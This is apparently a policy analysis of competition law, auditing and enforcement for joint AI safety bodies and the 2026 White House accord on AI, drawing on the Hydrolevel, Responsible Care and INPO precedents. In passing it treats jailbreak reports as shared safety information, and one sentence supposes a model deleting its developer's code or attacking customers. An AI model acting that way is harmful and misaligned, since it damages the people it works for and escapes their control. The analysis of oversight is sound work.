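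FINRA, the brokerage regulator that inspired SAFA, has another advantage. Courts have held that securities regulation can displace competition law where the two conflict, partly because the SEC supervises the conduct. SAFA would have no such supervisor. There is also little general guidance at present. US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to aicentral, and had not replaced them by July 2026.

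### ASME v. Hydrolevel

The Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows what can go wrong when a competitor's employee speaks for a standards body. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a safety code for boilers that most US states had adopted into law. One paragraph required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices.

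Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold a version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. Together they planned a letter to ASME asking whether a device with a time delay would satisfy the code.

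ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as their procedure required. Hardin wrote the reply himself and treated it as unofficial so that he did not have to refer it to the full committee. He suggested that a time delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply on the society's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the safety code.

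Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer in 1972 and asked ASME to correct it. By then James chaired the subcommittee. He stayed out of its discussion of the complaint, but helped draft a crucial sentence of the new reply. ASME now said it had not meant to ban time delays, but customers remained wary and Hydrolevel's business never recovered.

Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller's owner and the insurer settled, but ASME went to trial, and a jury set the damages at $3.3 million before trebling. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, because Hardin and James had acted with its apparent authority. Customers had believed the letter because it came from ASME, and ASME was the organisation best placed to prevent the abuse.

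The case bears directly on the urgent procedures an AI testing body might adopt. Hardin's unofficial response was a sensible shortcut for routine questions, but it let one person with an interest in the answer speak for the whole organisation. An employee of an FMF member could do similar damage in a weekend by rating a jailbreak in a rival's model as critical. The comparison is limited because the boiler code had legal force in most states and the FMF's ratings are voluntary.

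A vote by the whole membership can also be abused. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a fire-safety association would approve a plastic alternative. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost 394 to 390. A jury found the leading steel company liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the result. A joint testing body should therefore limit how many votes one company and its allies can control, and keep people with a stake in the outcome from answering technical questions alone.

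### The European rules

The European Union's main rule is Article 101 of its founding treaty, which bans agreements that restrict competition. It allows an exception if an agreement brings real benefits, consumers get a fair share of them, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (between competitors) explain how Article 101 applies to standards. Under the guidelines, an agreement to set a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use the standard on fair terms.

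Appia looks better suited to these conditions than a small club of developers because its working groups are open. SAFA might need to rely on the exception if its members had to follow its standards. A separate exemption for joint research covers competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less, so it would probably not cover the largest labs working together.

A 2021 car industry case shows where technical cooperation goes too far. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust. The European Commission found that they had also agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although the technology was available. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable,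 including a common design for the filler neck of the tank.

AI developers are subject to fewer legal minimums than carmakers, but they could make the same mistake with a minimum they set themselves. If members of a joint body agree to run a shared test, each should stay free to run harder ones and to advertise the results. An agreement not to exceed the minimum would protect the companies from competition on safety, the kind of competition the public most needs.

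### What officials and companies said in autumn 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September brought these legal questions into politics. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination might need government mediation or waivers of competition rules. Three days later, Lehane said OpenAI did not need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane was talking about safety cooperation in general, while Amodei also wanted to limit how fast the companies improved their models.

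Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers. His predecessor Lina Khan, a Democratic appointee, also opposed special treatment. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

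The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, was more open to giving guidance. On 17 September he said that the government was considering updating its advice on sharing cyberattack information to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered a meeting to any lab with a concern and said that none had asked for one. But by October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have made contact after Woodward spoke, or gone to other officials.

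The department's then acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, had already said in April that his team monitored information-sharing in AI (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). He declined to comment on the agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to share signs that competitors were copying their models.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition specialists whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse.

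A narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. The bill would help with warnings like Amazon's in June, but would not authorise a slowdown.

### Agreeing on a test and agreeing on a date

Distinguishing between kinds of agreement makes most of the disagreement easier to follow. The table shows how US law would probably treat four kinds.

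| Agreement | What each company still decides | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical warnings, such as a new jailbreak | How to respond and when to launch | Low, if nobody shares business plans |
| Use a common test | What score is acceptable and when to launch | Fairly low, if the test does not unfairly exclude rivals |
| Launch only models that reach a common pass mark | When to launch a model that passes | Uncertain, and higher for a closed group |
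| Delay all launches until a set date, or limit computing power | Very little | High, since a court could see a simple limit on output |

The first row has the clearest official support. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq notes that this statement does not settle questions about release dates or the pace of development. On the last row, Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument would persuade a court to uphold an agreement it saw as only a limit on output.

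The third row is the hardest and probably the most useful for safety. It would include Amodei's proposed checkpoints, which would require certain safeguards before release if a model showed a certain dangerous ability. It would also include the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett describe, if the pause applied only to the model that failed. A pass mark affects release timing only through what testers find in a particular model, so a company with a safer model can go ahead, whereas a shared date holds back safe and unsafe models alike. Companies could lower the legal risk further by letting independent experts set the mark and by publishing the reasons. If Congress or an agency made the mark compulsory, each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals.

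Competitors can learn too much about each other even under the safer kinds of agreement. If a company books a shared testing laboratory for the first week of March, its competitors can guess that a launch is coming in April. The secretariat should keep the schedule and the names of unreleased models confidential, and members should get results only after launch unless there is an urgent danger.

Precautions like these need lawyers, whose review adds another layer to the committee's work. In the earlier example, a draft spends an average of 20.3 weeks in three layers. Suppose the lawyers of six companies then review it at the same time, with each company taking two weeks and independently approving 95% of drafts. All six approve 74% of the time, so the extra layer takes an average of 2.7 weeks, counting repeat reviews, and brings the total to 23 weeks.

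Asking the government takes longer. A company or group can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department has traditionally aimed to answer requests about joint ventures within about 90 days of receiving all the documents. One of the Chamber's experts stressed that the replies would have to be prompt. A letter also does not stop a competitor from suing.

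A joint body can reduce this delay by asking for approval of its procedure instead of each test. If one 13-week review covered ten tests, it would add an average of 1.3 weeks per test, and the body could do other work in the meantime. The lawyers could then give the working groups a short list of subjects that never need review, such as scoring errors and software faults. A second list would cover subjects that members may not discuss, such as launch dates and prices.

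## Public reporting, outside audit and penalties

Competition law limits what rivals may promise each other, but it does little to make them keep safety promises. A promise is enforceable when there is a clearly stated duty, evidence of whether the company met it, a reviewer the company does not control, publication of the result, and a penalty for failure.

Suppose the members of a joint body promise to test new models for their ability to help with cyberattacks, and one company releases a small model without the test. If the promise covers only "appropriate" testing, the company can argue that a small model didn't need any. A clear duty would name the models, the test and the deadline, but it would change little by itself because nobody outside the company would know that it had skipped the test.

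Complete test records would show which models a company sold without testing. But if the company chooses which records to release, it can release only those of the models it tested. A reviewer can find the missing ones by asking for a list of every model on sale and comparing it with the records. If the company appoints the reviewer and alone receives the report, however, it can ignore the finding and hire someone less thorough the next year.

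Public reporting lets customers, insurers and governments react, but without an outside reviewer they have only the company's own account. A penalty gives the company a reason to run the test even if its customers don't care. If nobody reviews the reports, though, penalties would fall mostly on companies that honestly report their own failures, and the others would learn not to report theirs.

Public reporting, outside audit and penalties can sometimes replace one another. If a bank refuses to buy from a supplier with a bad audit, publishing the audit already penalizes the supplier through the lost sale. A confidential report can also work if it goes to a regulator with the power to act on it.

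### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the company signatories as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and, for xAI (part of SpaceX), Elon Musk. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the FMF, did not sign.

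The text describes four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
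4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices.

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding national-security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out those words, he says, because nobody can prove a company broke them. He finds the word "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. His reading is slightly harsh, since the pact ends with the statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the pact does not define "robust" controls or "alignment", as the AI governance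 specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, so a company could meet the commitment with almost any controls it liked.

The accord resembles pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. Its text mentions outside assessments but not embedded evaluators, which Amodei and Altman promised separately. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, treats embedding outside experts in development work as part of the accord, and thinks it goes further than the 2023 pledges in that respect. The accord is weaker on public reporting, because it does not require companies to publish anything, while the 2023 pledges included a commitment to report publicly what models can and cannot do.

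*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies' public conduct against the 2023 pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on the pledge to protect model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. They averaged 17% on it, and 11 of them scored zero. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret protections would also get zero. Customers and governments can't tell secret protections from missing ones either.

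### The task force and its deadlines

Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends around 12 February 2027.

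Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord. Michael is responsible for a system through which labs would warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders warned they would not tolerate late notification, but discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

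The accord itself had no deadlines, but the task force and the six signatories agreed on some when they met on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, according to the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes.

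These dates are an improvement because in January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't will clearly have missed a deadline. But the pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor hired on December 31 would have a month before the board committee meets, and the standards it should audit against might be only days old. The committees' first reviews will therefore probably rely on what the companies' own staff tell them.

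### Who chooses the auditor

Each company hires its own auditor. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the text does not set qualifications, define independence or give the government any part in choosing auditors. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company, though it can still do good work.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a field experiment that measured the effect of changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. It covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Half kept the usual system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second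 year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

Auditors under the usual system reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. Pollution is much easier to measure twice than the quality of a company's safety controls. But the incentive to please clients is the same, and an auditor of AI companies with six possible large clients may feel it more strongly than an Indian auditor with hundreds.

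Financial auditing offers a less drastic remedy. Companies listed on US stock exchanges pay their own auditors, but since 2002 a committee of independent directors has had to hire them. A separate oversight board inspects the larger audit firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The AI companies could copy part of this immediately by letting the independent board committee choose the auditor, set its fee and decide whether to dismiss it. The accord requires the committee only to oversee the auditor and receive its reports.

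Outsiders could take on other parts of oversight. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to a company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). SAFA would also accredit auditors, but it would hardly be an outsider, since three of the labs are founding it.

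### What a broken promise could cost

The accord has no penalties, but the FTC may be able to penalize companies that break it. The agency can act against companies that break public promises to consumers, even voluntary ones. Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't* (2023) made this argument about the Biden pledges and cited as precedents the FTC's many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow agreements on transferring Europeans' personal data.

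The December deadlines make such a case easier, because it would be fairly simple to prove that a company never hired an auditor, whereas it would be hard to prove that its controls were not "robust". The FTC would still have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. For a first offence it usually obtains an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. That would hurt a company much less than losing several weeks' lead over a rival.

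Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is therefore investigating some of the companies whose promises his task force is helping to put into practice. This could make the promises more credible, but it could also make enforcement depend on whether the administration favours a company. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, sees the same danger in the companies' regular meetings. She reads the president's signature as informal permission under competition law, which the government could withdraw if it disliked what the companies agreed. That permission would not protect the companies from private plaintiffs, some of whom have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

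David Sacks, who advises Trump, argues that the law would already punish companies that neglect safety problems. Safety advocates reply that the punishment would come only after the damage. Both are partly right. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful in advance, but only if the company expects victims to be able to trace the harm to its model.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

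The chemical industry tried a similar approach after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to follow six codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. At first the association did not require outside checks. It could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it didn't.

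In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which King and Lenox weighted by toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of business, and counted a plant as cleaner than its peers if it released less than predicted.

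Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work, because nobody would expose or punish them. Since companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from non-members in ways they could not measure. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

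The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, which membership seemed to reduce by more than two thirds. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's plant and may kill its workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. AI companies may respond similarly. They have strong reasons to stop a model from deleting their code or attacking their customers, and weaker reasons to spend months on a danger that would mainly hurt strangers. Outside audits are therefore most valuable for dangers such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

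The research on Responsible Care was possible only because a law required every large plant to publish comparable figures. No such record exists for AI, so researchers might not be able to tell if the accord's signatories improved more slowly than other developers over the next five years.

### INPO: peer inspection with a regulator behind it

The US nuclear industry built a much stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Within a year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees describes how it works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

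INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks, roughly every 18 to 24 months. The team includes experienced people on loan from other operators, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. They watch the staff at work, compare what they see with detailed written criteria and discuss their findings with the company's leaders. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where a poor rating is embarrassing.

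Plants also face financial pressure because the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can order a plant to close.

Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but its owner did little until the NRC shut the plant down in March 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

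The industry's record improved in these years. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at the average US reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Rees's evidence comes mainly from interviews and documents, which are more useful for explaining how the pressure worked than for measuring its effect.

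The table compares the two older programmes with the AI bodies.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI bodies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear duty | Six codes, which each company applied at its own pace | Detailed inspection criteria | General promises, with more detailed standards planned |
| Evidence | Emissions figures required by law | Regular two-week inspections | Company documents and some outside tests |
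| Reviewer | None required | INPO, with staff from other operators | Under the accord, an auditor each company hires |
| Publication | Emissions figures | Ratings secret, regulator's own reports public | Mostly each company's choice, apart from some state laws |
| Cost for failure | Very little | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure | Bad publicity and possible FTC action |
| Members' rivalry | Competed for customers | Mostly local monopolies | Compete directly |

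AI companies share the nuclear operators' strongest motive, since a disaster caused by one lab's model could bring strict rules on all of them, but they lack almost everything else that made INPO work. The last row may be the hardest to change. In the 1980s an electricity company in Ohio lost nothing by helping one in Florida, because their customers could not switch. If an Anthropic engineer spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI's training systems, OpenAI's lawyers would worry about any notes the engineer took. An AI version of INPO would therefore need permanent inspectors who don't work for a rival, which would make it more expensive.

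Insurance might be easier to copy. An insurer that covered several labs would have its own reason to demand inspections and could charge a lab more after a poor result. But it would need to estimate how likely a large loss was, and AI has little history to base that on.

### Confidential review or publication

INPO's supporters argue that secrecy makes people frank, because a plant manager is more likely to show inspectors a recurring fault if the finding will not be published. The dispute reached the courts in the 1980s, after a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had given it in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if the government released it.

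The case for publication is that a company can go years without acting on a confidential finding, as Peach Bottom's owner did, and that customers and neighbours can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about.

The choice between confidential review and publication depends on how many problems staff disclose and what share of those the company fixes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's staff know of 100 safety problems. Under confidential review, they tell the inspectors about 80, and the company fixes half of those, or 40. If the inspectors publish everything, public pressure makes the company fix 90% of the problems staff disclose. Publication then leads to more fixes as long as staff disclose at least 45 problems. If they become so cautious that they disclose only 30, the company fixes 27, and confidential review would have been safer.

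Nobody has measured these rates for AI. One case suggests that a company can be frank with outside testers even when their findings may be published. In 2026, OpenAI gave two outside groups access to its internal systems and let them publish the vulnerabilities they found. But OpenAI chose to take part, and a company that expected worse findings might have refused.

INPO's secrecy was also easier to defend because the NRC inspected the same plants and published its own reports. CAISI, the AI equivalent of the NRC, tests models only by agreement, and the administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments. If AI auditors also report in private, the public may learn about a serious fault only after an accident.

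The two sides mostly disagree about publishing details, so a joint body could set separate rules for details and results. It could always publish who did the audit, what they had access to, how many serious problems they found and how many the company has fixed. Descriptions of a jailbreak or flaw could stay confidential until the company fixes it, for up to perhaps 90 days. Anything that would help someone make a weapon could stay secret permanently, but a government agency should see it. Staff who report problems would remain anonymous. Publishing the number of problems could tempt a company to find fewer, so the report should also include how much testing the auditor did.

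### The missing public seat

Critics also object to who took part in making the accord. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, called it an agreement not to give the public a voice. Austin argues that a few executives and officials are making decisions for everyone in private meetings, and that SAFA, which unlike FINRA has no regulator overseeing it, would be no more democratic. Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

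In a poll that Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. This suggests that the public might accept more delay than the companies would, but it doesn't settle who should write the standards, since people who want independent experts involved may not want a seat for themselves.

The task force must consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, but they get no vote. In the chemical industry, Responsible Care had a public advisory panel, yet its members were improving more slowly than other companies at the time. INPO had no public seat either, but the NRC is a public body that answers to Congress and holds open hearings. A public seat therefore matters most for an organisation like SAFA, which would have no such agency above it.

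Public members could contribute to decisions that depend on values, such as which dangers to prioritise, how much risk is acceptable before a release and what the body publishes. They would be of little help in choosing virology questions. They would need pay, their own technical adviser and the right to publish a dissent, because a single volunteer among company lawyers could easily be ignored. Someone other than the companies should appoint them. Consumer groups, patients' organisations and unions could each nominate candidates, though they would disagree among themselves, and no small group can represent everyone AI affects.

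SAFA's founders could still write these seats into its charter before it opens. Adding them later would probably require the consent of companies that would lose some voting power.
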